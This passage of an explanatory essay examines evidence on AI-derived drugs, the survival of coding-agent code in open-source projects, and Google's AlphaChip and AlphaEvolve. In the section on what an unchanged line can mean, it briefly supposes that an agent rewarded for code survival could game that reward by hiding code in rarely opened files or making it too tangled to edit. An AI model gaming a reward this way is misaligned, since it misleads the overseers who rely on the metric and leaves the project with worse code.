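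Most participants who finished the first year continued into an extension, in which the placebo patients switched to the 400 mg dose. Their scans should then have started to improve if the drug worked, but they didn't. In a statement on Alliance to Cure's *Recursion's REC-994* (2025), the company said on 5 May 2025 that the early trends had not lasted, whether patients had stayed on the higher dose or moved up to it. Global Genes, a rare-disease organisation, reported that results in patients who switched from placebo were indistinguishable from what doctors would expect without treatment. The decision to stop came three months after the promising announcement.

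This is good evidence that the early signal was noise, but it doesn't prove that REC-994 has no effect. The extension had no placebo group of its own, and a trial this small could miss a modest benefit. Recursion was also cutting other projects at the time, and a company with a tight budget may reasonably drop a drug that a patient with no alternatives would still want tested. A year later, the patient group Alliance to Cure announced in *REC-994 Assets Transferred* that it had taken over the drug's development under a licence from Recursion.

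Rentosertib is at an earlier stage. Insilico's 2024 paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describes how the company's AI system identified TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, and then generated molecules to block it. Insilico took about 18 months to go from target to candidate drug, which it announced in February 2021, and the drug later passed a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers. AI shortened the search, but the later trials still had to last long enough to measure the drug's effect on the disease.

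According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the first trial in patients, published in 2025, randomly assigned 71 people in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Its main purpose was again to check safety, but it drew attention for its results on forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

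A rise in lung capacity would be remarkable, because the standard drugs for this disease only slow its decline. But each group had about 18 patients, the 98.4 mL comes from the best of three schedules, and one person's readings can differ by 100 mL between visits. Lung capacity is also a surrogate outcome, though a reasonable one, since patients who lose it faster tend to die sooner. The 12-week improvement needs a longer trial before anyone relies on it, because REC-994's better scans at 12 months did not last.

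No such trial appears to have reported results yet. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* still describes rentosertib's efficacy as unconfirmed, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a second study, with 60 patients in the United States, as still to come. That study will also last only 12 weeks.

Rentosertib has one advantage over baricitinib for learning why a drug works. Its designers built it to block TNIK, so a clear benefit would be fairly good evidence that TNIK was the right target. Blood markers of scarring also fell in the trial, as expected if blocking TNIK reduces scarring. But drugs of this type often act on several proteins, so the evidence would be stronger if a chemically different TNIK blocker had the same effect.

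### Who pays for the wait

While RECOVERY was running, half of its patients went without baricitinib. If the drug would have helped them as much as it helped the others, it would have prevented about 65 deaths among the 4,008 people on usual care. The trial's estimate is uncertain, so the true number could be as low as 5 or as high as 120. The lag is longer for rentosertib, Insilico's drug for lung fibrosis. About half of patients with the disease die within three to five years of diagnosis, so if rentosertib works, it will have come too late for many of those who were diagnosed when Insilico announced it.

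The opposite mistake harmed patients in CAST, where the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 people who took them. Doctors outside the trial had been prescribing the same drugs without a comparison group that could have revealed the extra deaths.

The two cases give a rough idea of how confident someone should be in a drug before using it without waiting for trial results. A hypothetical drug might prevent one death per 60 patients if it works, like baricitinib, and cause one per 21 if it doesn't, like the drugs in CAST. Giving it to everyone at once would save lives on average only if the chance that it works is above 74%. Most failed drugs are useless rather than harmful, which lowers this threshold, and doctors already knew baricitinib's side effects from years of use in arthritis. But giving an untested drug to everyone leaves no comparison group to show whether it works.

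Trials can reduce the harm done by waiting for results while still comparing treated patients with a control group. RECOVERY treated half its patients with baricitinib from the first day, and an independent committee reviewed the results every two to four weeks in case the answer became clear early. In CAST, a similar committee had the two drugs stopped in 1989, long before the trial was due to end.

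Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to test whether patients do better, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *JAMA*, followed 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each for a particular use. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for 20 of the 46 (43%), but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. Ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still awaiting a decision.

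The gap between 20 and 29 arises largely because a confirmatory trial can also use a surrogate. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues examined, 21 were based on how long patients went before their cancer grew or they died, and 19 on how long patients lived. For many of these drugs, the regulator had only replaced an early surrogate with a later one. Some of the other drugs may still prolong life in ways that the trials were too small or too short to detect.

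Accelerated approval also gives the drug's maker some control over when the confirmatory result arrives. Once the company can sell the drug, it has little reason to hurry a trial that could force the drug off the market. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while the manufacturer contested its removal. In late 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

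## Agent-written code after it is merged

Software projects put AI-written work into use much faster than hospitals do. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs, submits a change as a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to a project. If the automatic tests pass and a maintainer approves, the maintainer merges the change, and people may be running it the same day, with no confirmatory trial required.

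Code can pass its tests and still be faulty, because tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Another possible check is what happens to the code later. The data are easy to get, because version-control software records the date and author of every change to every line. Several teams have used these records to study whether code from agents lasts as long as code from people, and their findings differ.

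### How long a line survives

The teams borrowed their main method, survival analysis, from medicine. A line of code "survives" until someone changes or deletes it. Some lines enter the project much later than others, and most are still unchanged when a study ends. Statisticians call the unchanged lines *censored* because we know only that they lasted at least until the study ended.

A Kaplan-Meier curve shows the estimated share of lines still unchanged after each length of time, and uses censored lines for as long as anyone observed them. If $d_i$ lines change at age $t_i$, out of $n_i$ that were unchanged and still under observation just before, the share surviving to age $t$ is

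$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Suppose a study follows ten lines. Two change 10 days after being merged, which leaves 80% unchanged. Four others were merged late, so the study ends when they are 20 days old. One of the remaining four changes at 30 days, and the estimated survival rate falls to 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Counting the four censored lines as survivors would give 70%, and excluding them would give 50%.

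To compare two groups, researchers usually report a *hazard ratio*. The hazard is the rate at which lines that have lasted until now are changing. If 1 in 1,000 surviving human lines changes on a given day, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means that 1.5 in 1,000 surviving agent lines change that day. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines change more slowly. If the ratio stays constant, the two curves are related by

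$$S_{\text{agent}}(t) = S_{\text{human}}(t)^{\text{HR}}$$

If 75% of human-written lines survive for six months and the hazard ratio is 1.5, about 65% of agent-written lines survive that long. The ratio often changes as code ages, in which case the published figure is an average.

### Three answers

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) try to explain why the published studies disagree. They report that Popescu, Gros and colleagues (*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, 2026) checked whether newly added lines were still intact up to three weeks later. Human contributions kept all their lines more often than contributions from any of the five agents, but the differences were small.

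Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Within the same project, agent lines changed at about the same rate as human lines (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But the rate of corrective changes, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, was 49% higher for agent lines (hazard ratio 1.49, 1.05 to 2.12). By 180 days after merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

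In the raw counts from the same data, 75.8% of agent lines were intact at the end, compared with 65.6% of human lines. This apparent advantage disappeared once the analysis allowed for the age of the lines and the projects they came from. Agent lines were newer on average, so they had had less time to change, and the two kinds of code were spread unevenly over projects.

An earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), tested the idea that agent code is "disposable", merged quickly and soon rewritten. It found no sign of this in 215 projects. Agent lines changed at a 17% lower rate than human lines in the same project when every pull request counted equally (hazard ratio 0.83, interval 0.75 to 0.93), but the difference was not significant when every line counted equally.

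The team explains the choice with a hypothetical project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. As a result, 91% of the human lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests have. The 91% comes from a single large pull request, so the 1% better describes a typical contribution.

### Eighty-eight analyses of the same lines

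For the reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues went back to the 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to those 215 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). They identified nine choices that such a study has to make:

1. how to follow a line as the code around it moves
2. which files to leave out
3. whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
4. what counts as a change
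5. how to infer the reason for a change
6. whether to compare code across all repositories or only within each one
7. how to calculate the uncertainty
8. how long to watch
9. how to identify whoever made the change

One common method of tracking a line of code checks whether the text at its original line number is still the same, so inserting a line at the top of a file can make everything below it look new. Rahman and colleagues checked 299 lines by hand and estimated that only 36% of the changes this method recorded had really happened, compared with 99% for a method that follows the line itself through moves and renamed files.

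The choice of files mattered too. Many repositories contain files that a program generates and periodically rewrites in full. Including these files raised the share of human lines that had changed from 25.0% to 46.5%, and most of the difference came from a single file.

Other choices, such as how to weight the code, have no right answer. Devin, an agent that its maker sells as an autonomous software engineer, contributed one pull request of 36,537 lines, which was 42% of all its code in the data. Fewer than 5% of those lines had changed. Across repositories, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line counted equally, 1.19 when every pull request did, and 1.56 when every block of adjacent lines did. Devin's code therefore appears to last longer than human code under the first weighting, but not as long under the other two.

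The team ran every workable combination of the choices that define the lines, the unit, the change and the comparison. It did this separately for Devin and for four agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot. This produced 88 analyses, or *specifications*. A *specification curve* is a chart that sorts all the results by size and marks the choices behind each one underneath. It is meant to keep a result from depending on one analyst's preferences.

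For the supervised agents, the choices changed the size of the effect but rarely its direction, with 42 of the 44 hazard ratios below 1. For Devin, the result depended heavily on how the team calculated uncertainty. The table counts the 22 specifications that compare Devin's code with human code across all repositories.

| Assumption about the lines | Devin's code changes later | No clear difference | Devin's code changes sooner |
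|---|---|---|---|
| All lines are independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Lines in one pull request are related | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Lines in one repository are related | 1 | 18 | 3 |

The hazard ratios are the same in every row. Only the confidence intervals around them differ.

### Why 2,000 lines can be four pieces of evidence

Suppose an agent and a human developer each write a 500-line module for each of four projects. A year later, the maintainers have replaced three of the agent's modules and one of the human's, so 1,500 of the agent's 2,000 lines are gone and 500 of the human's 2,000. If each line had changed or survived independently, a gap this large would almost never occur by chance.

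But the maintainers made only eight decisions, one per module. If they had picked four of the eight modules at random, the split would have been at least as uneven as three to one nearly half the time (in 34 of the 70 possible selections). So the data give no reason to think the agent's code is worse.

A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that $n$ lines are worth when they come in groups of $m$, and the fates of lines in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$:

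$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In the example, all the lines in a module have the same outcome, so $\rho$ is 1 and the agent's 2,000 lines provide as much information as four independent lines. Even if $\rho$ were 0.1, they would provide only as much as 39.

The same is true of real repositories, where one commit (a saved set of changes) can alter hundreds of lines. When Rahman and colleagues accounted for this in Devin's line-by-line comparison, the standard error grew almost fiftyfold, and the interval around Devin's hazard ratio of 0.90 widened from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. Because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, the roughly 466,000 lines from Devin and from people carried about as much information as 200 independent lines.

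The team also shuffled the labels "agent" and "human" among the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses, to see what chance would produce. The shuffled data often gave at least as many "sooner" results as the three found for Devin. The supervised agents' code lasted significantly longer in 13 of 22 specifications across repositories and 11 of 22 within repositories, and shuffling rarely produced that many. Most of that effect came from Copilot, whose lines changed about a third more slowly than human lines in the same repositories.

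None of the 22 comparisons within repositories found a difference between Devin's code and human code, but this doesn't mean that Devin's code lasts as long. Only 31 repositories contained both kinds, so the comparisons could reliably have detected a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

Rahman and colleagues then applied approximations of the other teams' methods to their own data. Like Xia and Miller, they found no overall difference between agent and human code within repositories. With Popescu and colleagues' method, Claude Code and Devin did worse than people, but Codex and Copilot did better. When they compared code only within the same repositories, only Copilot's code differed from human code, and it lasted longer. The short life of agent code in Popescu and colleagues' study may therefore be partly due to which projects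 people use agents in, though a rerun on different data can't prove this. On present evidence, any general difference in how long agent and human code lasts is probably small compared with the differences between projects.

### What an unchanged line can mean

Even a precise survival estimate would not show whether the code is good. Devin's 36,537 lines may have gone untouched because they work well, because few people use that part of the program, or because nobody has read them since the merge. Code with a security hole also survives if no one notices the hole.

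Developers often build on code that turns out to be useful, so a change is not always a bad sign. Sawada and colleagues, as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found that the most common reason to modify agent-written files was to extend a feature, while for human-written files it was to fix a bug. In another project, one commit rewrote 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic style check. The edits to 111 of those lines affected only things like names, values or formatting.

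Some early changes are the agent finishing its work. When Devin modified its own code, the change typically came within three days of the merge. In a sample of 20 such commits, 14 continued the original task or started the next in a series. When Copilot modified its own code, the change typically came after six weeks and was mostly for unrelated maintenance.

Code survival is a weak surrogate endpoint because code can last for reasons unrelated to its quality. It would also be a dangerous training reward, because an agent could earn it by putting code in files that people rarely open or by making the code so tangled that nobody dares to edit it.

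### Who chose the task, and who approved the result

Si and colleagues assigned research ideas at random, but none of these studies assigned tasks to agents and people that way. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of five agents' pull requests, suggests that people may give agents limited, well-specified tasks. Code for such tasks might last longer regardless of who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues' results changed little when they controlled for each file's age and activity, and whether it was new or contained tests, but they had no measure of task difficulty.

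Projects also differ widely. In one repository, 17% of the supervised agents' lines had changed, compared with 93% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. Three-quarters of the 215 repositories contained code from Devin or from the supervised agents but not both, and Devin's repositories had more contributors than the rest. Comparing code only within a repository removes these differences, but comparing Devin with humans this way excludes the human code in 162 of the 193 repositories that contained human code.

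All these studies follow only merged code, so reviewers affect the results before tracking begins. In Kraishan's data, maintainers merged 43% of Copilot's pull requests, compared with 76% of those from people and 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex. Copilot's pull requests also received more human reviews than any other agent's, averaging 3.6 each. Its durable code had therefore passed unusually strict review. A project that will keep reviewing just as strictly can rely on this result, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if the project reviewed less strictly.

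Xia and Miller found that in projects where the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, agent-written lines changed about 6% faster relative to human-written lines. But the six project characteristics in their model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects, and projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways too.

The labels that separate agent-written from human-written code are imperfect. *Will It Survive?* examined 325 pull requests attributed to agents and found that people had made all the substantive changes in 6% of them and some of the changes in another 22%. In the reanalysis, about 5.5% of the pull requests labeled as human showed signs of AI help. This mixing tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

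### Bugs and reverts

Xia and Miller's hazard ratio of 1.49 for corrective changes is worrying, and it matters more than their reassuring overall result because bug fixes are closer to what a project cares about than changes in general. The ratio depends on correctly inferring why someone made each change. Xia and Miller classified commits mainly by applying rules to the commit message and the files involved, and used a language model for unclear cases. These classifications agreed almost perfectly with one author's labels on 100 commits.

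Rahman and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their data, and the result depended on the classifier. The corrective hazard ratio was 0.68 when keyword rules were applied first and 1.37 when language models did the classifying, and neither was statistically significant. The 1.37 deserves more weight because the language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and much better than the keyword rules did. The 1.37 is also close to Xia and Miller's figure.

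Keyword rules can misclassify changes in ways that affect agents in particular, even when no agent is trying to influence the measurement. The commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines began with the word "fix", so the rules counted it as a bug fix. In *Will It Survive?*, a search for "auth", meant to find security work, could also match "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their commits. Matching parts of words classified 30% of changes to agent code as preventive maintenance, compared with 19% for human code. Matching whole words removed most of the difference.

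A study with a different design gives Xia and Miller some support. According to Rahman and colleagues, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for verified fixes in the 30 days after a merge and found that the odds of needing one were 62% higher for agents' pull requests. Given both studies, it is more likely than not that agent code in open-source projects has needed more fixes.

That doesn't have to mean agent code contained more bugs. People may watch an agent's code more closely and find more of its faults. Agents also made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent lines in Xia and Miller's data, and an agent that promptly repairs its own mistakes would raise the count. Xia and Miller found that when the share of agent code in a project was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The pattern held for commits by human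 developers alone, so people were doing part of the extra repair work. But the model they describe does not adjust for calendar time, so a general rise in both agent use and bug fixing could produce the same pattern.

A revert, which undoes a change completely, looks like a clearer sign of failure. Kraishan counted reverts within 90 days of merging:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted |
|---|---|---|
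| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. The figures for Codex and Devin differ significantly from the human one, but much of the gap could reflect the projects, since only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the full dataset came from repositories that also supplied human ones. Some reverts may also be attributed to the wrong pull request. Kraishan detected them by looking for revert-like messages among later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, and in a busy file such a commit may be undoing somebody else's work.

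Xia and Miller compared within projects and estimated a hazard ratio of 1.42 for reverts, with an interval from 0.57 to 3.54. Their data contain too few reverts to show whether agents cause more or fewer of them.

Automatic security scans are no more conclusive. Kraishan found at least one suspicious pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones, but Xia and Miller found 14% more warnings per line in agent code, and 51% more of the severe ones. The scans used different rules and covered different periods. They also examined the code as it was merged, so their results are only predictions of trouble, and nobody checked whether attackers ever exploited the flaws.

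All these results describe agents that have since changed. Kraishan and Rahman's team followed code merged by the end of July 2025. In the first half of 2026, Devin opened pull requests in only six of the 215 repositories, so even a clear finding about its earlier work would have come too late for most of those projects. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026, but they could observe the newest code for at most a few weeks.

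### Replacing a program that already works

The comparison is easier when the task is to translate a working program into another programming language, because developers can run the old and new versions on the same input and investigate every difference. The old version provides the counterfactual that most merged code lacks. One example is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust, which became news in July 2026.

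Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig's would let through, but it can't check whether the program does what it should, and developers can switch off some of its checks. Existing tests may also miss faults that appear only after weeks of continuous running or on unusual machines. Some users may depend on a bug that the new version fixed.

Production use can reveal such problems, but bug reports normally rise after any large release. A fair test would compare crashes per hour of use in the Rust version with those in the last Zig version, on similar machines and the same length of time after each release. Counting surviving lines would be useless here because a complete port replaces every line of the old program on the same day, including those that worked.

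## Chip layouts and scheduling rules in use at Google

When a company keeps using an AI system's solution in its own products, that is some evidence that the solution works, because the company suffers much of the harm if it doesn't. Google makes this argument for AlphaChip, which arranges components on computer chips, and for AlphaEvolve, which wrote a rule that helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google has used both for years, but it holds most of the data on how well they have worked.

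### Placing memory on a chip

A computer chip has dozens of blocks, each with its own function. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are memory units and other large components, and millions of standard cells, the small circuits that perform logic. The position of the macros affects the length of the wires, and so the chip's speed and power use. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) report in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that human designers took months to arrange the macros, and that design software needed up to 72 hours to evaluate each attempt.

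Their method, which Google later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning. It places the macros on a grid one at a time, a simpler program adds clusters of standard cells, and AlphaChip receives a reward for the whole layout:

$$R = -\text{Wirelength} - \lambda\,\text{Congestion} - \gamma\,\text{Density}$$

A program estimates the wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around the ends of each connection and adding the rectangle's width and height. Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the busiest tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density count. The *proxy cost* is the negative of the reward, so a lower cost is better.

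AlphaChip needs tens of thousands of attempts to learn, so scoring each one has to take only milliseconds. The score it uses, the proxy cost, is therefore a surrogate endpoint for what Google wants, which is a block that is small, uses little power and meets its timing, meaning that every signal arrives in time for the chip's clock.

AlphaChip tended to put the macros in a ring around the standard cells, which shortened the wires but could look odd to engineers used to neat rows of macros. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) recall in *That Chip Has Sailed* that they worked for a long time to win the trust of Google's chip team, even after AlphaChip's layouts were scoring better than human ones.

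The 2021 paper compared AlphaChip's layouts with human designers' layouts for five blocks of a TPU, Google's own AI chip. AlphaChip took less than six hours for each block. Design software predicted that its worst timing miss would be smaller than the human designers' on all five blocks, and that it would use less power on three and less wire on three. Mirhoseini and colleagues describe AlphaChip's layouts as "superior or comparable", which is a fair summary of these results. But the results are all predictions, since nobody measured a finished chip of each design.

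### What a working chip shows

Goldie and colleagues list the AlphaChip layouts that Google has sent to manufacturing: 10 in the TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in the v5p in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium in October 2022. Google also adopted seven for Axion, a processor for its data centres.

According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, a block of a chip is unusable if its signals arrive much more than 150 trillionths of a second late or if its wiring is too congested. A working chip that uses AlphaChip's layouts therefore shows that those layouts were good enough to ship.

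Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts doesn't show that they beat the best alternative, because Google has not reported building the same chip both ways. A new TPU may be faster than the last one because of a better overall design or manufacturing process. Its speed also depends on its other blocks, including any that people laid out. The chip team presumably chose which blocks to give AlphaChip, which confounds the comparison just as it does when developers choose which coding tasks to give an agent.

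AlphaChip did not produce the final layouts alone either. For the first TPU to use it, Google shortened the wires in AlphaChip's layouts by about 1% using simulated annealing, an older method. Another company then did the detailed wiring.

Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is better evidence than a single working chip. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and critic of AlphaChip, has suggested that Google might accept inferior layouts to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues reply that Google cares far more about the efficiency of its TPUs, a multi-billion-dollar project, than about a paper. Their reply is strong, especially since they say Google has used AlphaChip for a larger share of the blocks in each new TPU generation. But a chip team could sensibly prefer AlphaChip because it saves months of work, even if its layouts are no better than human ones.

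Engineers can test whether AlphaChip's layouts are better without building a second chip, by laying out the same block in several ways and comparing the results in design software. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind study of 20 TPU blocks that Google ran this way in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked its layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, ahead of human experts. It beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1, with ties on the rest.

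This is the best evidence for AlphaChip, because it compares alternatives for the same blocks and the engineers didn't know which was which. But Google has released only a short summary of it. According to Goldie and colleagues, standard licences for commercial tools forbid public comparisons, so outsiders can't check the rankings or learn which tools lost. The result also doesn't cover versions of those tools released since 2020.

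### The dispute over the best alternative

In their first assessment, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's published code on other chip designs and found that simulated annealing generally did better. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the ones that improve it. It also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, though less often over time, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre one.

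In 2024, Markov reviewed this study and an unpublished one from inside Google and reached a similar conclusion. He told Communications of the ACM that AlphaChip was "not better than annealing" and much slower than commercial tools. Goldie and colleagues, who have their own interest as AlphaChip's inventors, object that Markov co-wrote the unpublished study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

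Their technical objections to the 2023 study were more important. Cheng's team had not pre-trained AlphaChip by training it on other blocks first. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. The team had also used 26 programs to collect training experience instead of 512, and half as many graphics processors. It had stopped training too early, and its test designs used older manufacturing processes than Google's chips.

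*Nature* investigated the 2021 paper and published an addendum in September 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as finding "little that actually needs correcting". The investigation cleared the paper but didn't settle whether AlphaChip was better than a well-tuned alternative. Google released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip alongside the addendum, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. That release made a fairer test possible.

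Cheng and colleagues then repeated their study with that version in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They used 256 collecting programs, doubled the recommended training time and added designs for 7-nanometre processes, which are closer to those Google uses. On the one TPU-era test design that Google had made public, their AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's reference result, so they were probably running AlphaChip properly.

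They compared the methods on three designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip had smaller total timing misses in most cases. On the two larger designs, human experts generally did better than AlphaChip. The table shows the results for one of these, a processor called BlackParrot, in a 7-nanometre process.

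| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length | Total timing misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.908 | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.3 m | 425 ns |
| Human expert | 1.186 | 6.5 m | 357 ns |

The human layout has the worst proxy cost, but only a commercial tool's layout has shorter wires and smaller timing misses, with 6.1 metres of wire and 240 nanoseconds of timing misses. AlphaChip needed about 25 times as much computing as annealing, if one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary processors.

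One likely reason is that the proxy cost is a poor guide to the final result. Cheng and colleagues compared how the proxy cost and the final measurements ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of another design, all with fairly low proxy costs. Their correlations imply that the layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs and smaller total timing misses in only about 55%, when chance alone would give 50%.

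Goldie and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this analysis by arguing that useful training signals are often only weakly related to the real goal, and that the analysis left out layouts with high proxy costs. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up by part of the AlphaChip team, also reports that the approximations do not significantly harm the feedback. These findings are compatible, because a proxy can help AlphaChip learn to avoid terrible layouts and still be of little use for choosing among good ones.

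Pre-training mattered less than Google's reply suggested, at least on these designs. In the 2021 paper, it shortened training on a small open-source processor called Ariane by more than 30 hours. Cheng and colleagues saw no such reduction on versions of the same processor. But when they joined four copies of it into one large design, AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch and succeeded with pre-training, though annealing still produced a better layout. Google was therefore right that leaving out pre-training could be unfair.

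The choice of baseline probably explains much of the disagreement. When Mirhoseini and colleagues tried annealing, its layouts needed 14.4% more wire than AlphaChip's. Cheng and colleagues gave their annealing more kinds of moves and had it periodically copy its best layouts and continue from those. A weak version of an old method is a poor counterfactual because a company could use a better version instead.

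Evidence from public designs now favours annealing and commercial tools over AlphaChip. This doesn't show that Google's engineers chose badly, because Google trained AlphaChip on its own TPU blocks, and it may do better on more of those than on open-source processors. Cheng and colleagues' main comparison also excluded a newer variant that uses a better program to place the standard cells. The most relevant test would compare AlphaChip with today's best alternatives on Google's current blocks, and only Google can run it.

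### A scheduling rule short enough to read

AlphaEvolve gives a language model a program to improve, scores the proposed changes and builds on the best ones. One program it developed is a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* says the rule targets stranded resources. If a machine has run out of memory, for example, its free processors are stranded because no job can use them.

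Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give the whole rule. Suppose that a job would take a share *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a share *m* of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a score of

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Borg gives priority to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and more than 2 when they differ, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate.

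Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. The first machine has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so the job would take a quarter of each, for a score of −2.5. The second has 20 cores but only 10 gigabytes free, for a score of about −9. Borg would place the job on the first machine. On the second, the job would leave 18 cores free but only 2 gigabytes of memory.

Engineers can easily see why the scheduling rule should work, and they can check what it does in unusual cases. For example, it sends a job that needs many cores but little memory to a machine with many free cores and little free memory. Engineers can see AlphaChip's layouts just as easily, but nobody can tell from its neural network why it put a macro in one place and not another.

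Google also limited the harm that a bad rule could do. Borg uses the rule only to rank machines it has already found able to run the job, so a poor ranking would mostly waste capacity, and engineers could restore the old rule. Before using the new rule, they tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, and it beat the existing rule. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator's results. Google DeepMind (2025) said in May that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

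### Measuring a small gain every day

The outcome of the scheduling rule is easier to measure than the benefit of a chip layout. Google makes a new generation of TPUs only every year or so, whereas Borg assigns jobs all the time, and Google can measure stranded capacity every day. Daily measurements help when the effect is as small as 0.7%.

Suppose engineers run the new rule in a randomly chosen half of the data centres and the old rule in the rest. The difference between the halves might vary by 3 percentage points from day to day for unrelated reasons, which would hide a gain of 0.7 points on any one day. If the days were independent, the uncertainty in the average would fall to 3/√400, or 0.15 points, after 400 days, and the gain would be clear. Real days are not independent, since a busy week affects all seven of its days, so the comparison would need to run for longer.

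If Google only compared capacity before and after the change, averaging over many days wouldn't isolate the effect of the new rule. The mix of jobs or machines might have shifted at about the same time, and a longer record would include that shift too. Novikov and colleagues don't describe a randomised comparison. The agreement with the simulator is reassuring because the simulator can run both rules on the same jobs, but Google also built and ran the simulator.

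The 0.7% is also a gain over Google's previous rule. A good engineer given the same simulator and the same amount of time might have found an equally good rule, so the figure doesn't show how much credit AlphaEvolve deserves. That hardly matters to Google, which wanted the capacity, but it matters more to a company deciding whether to buy AlphaEvolve, which Google now sells. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) include the 0.7% in their announcement to customers, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*.

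### Who holds the outcome data

The 0.7% figure is more convincing than the claims about AlphaChip's superiority, because it measures something close to what Google wanted and the published rule gives a clear reason to expect a gain. But both claims come from Google, which has published neither the daily capacity figures for the two scheduling rules nor the full results of its blind study of chip layouts. The researchers who tested baricitinib for COVID-19, by contrast, published the number of deaths with and without the drug.

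Google has good reasons to keep some of this private, since TPU designs are valuable and the tool makers' licences restrict what it can say. But because Google holds all the data, it can also choose which comparisons to run and which to publish. If AlphaChip had lost a later blind study, outsiders might never have heard about it.

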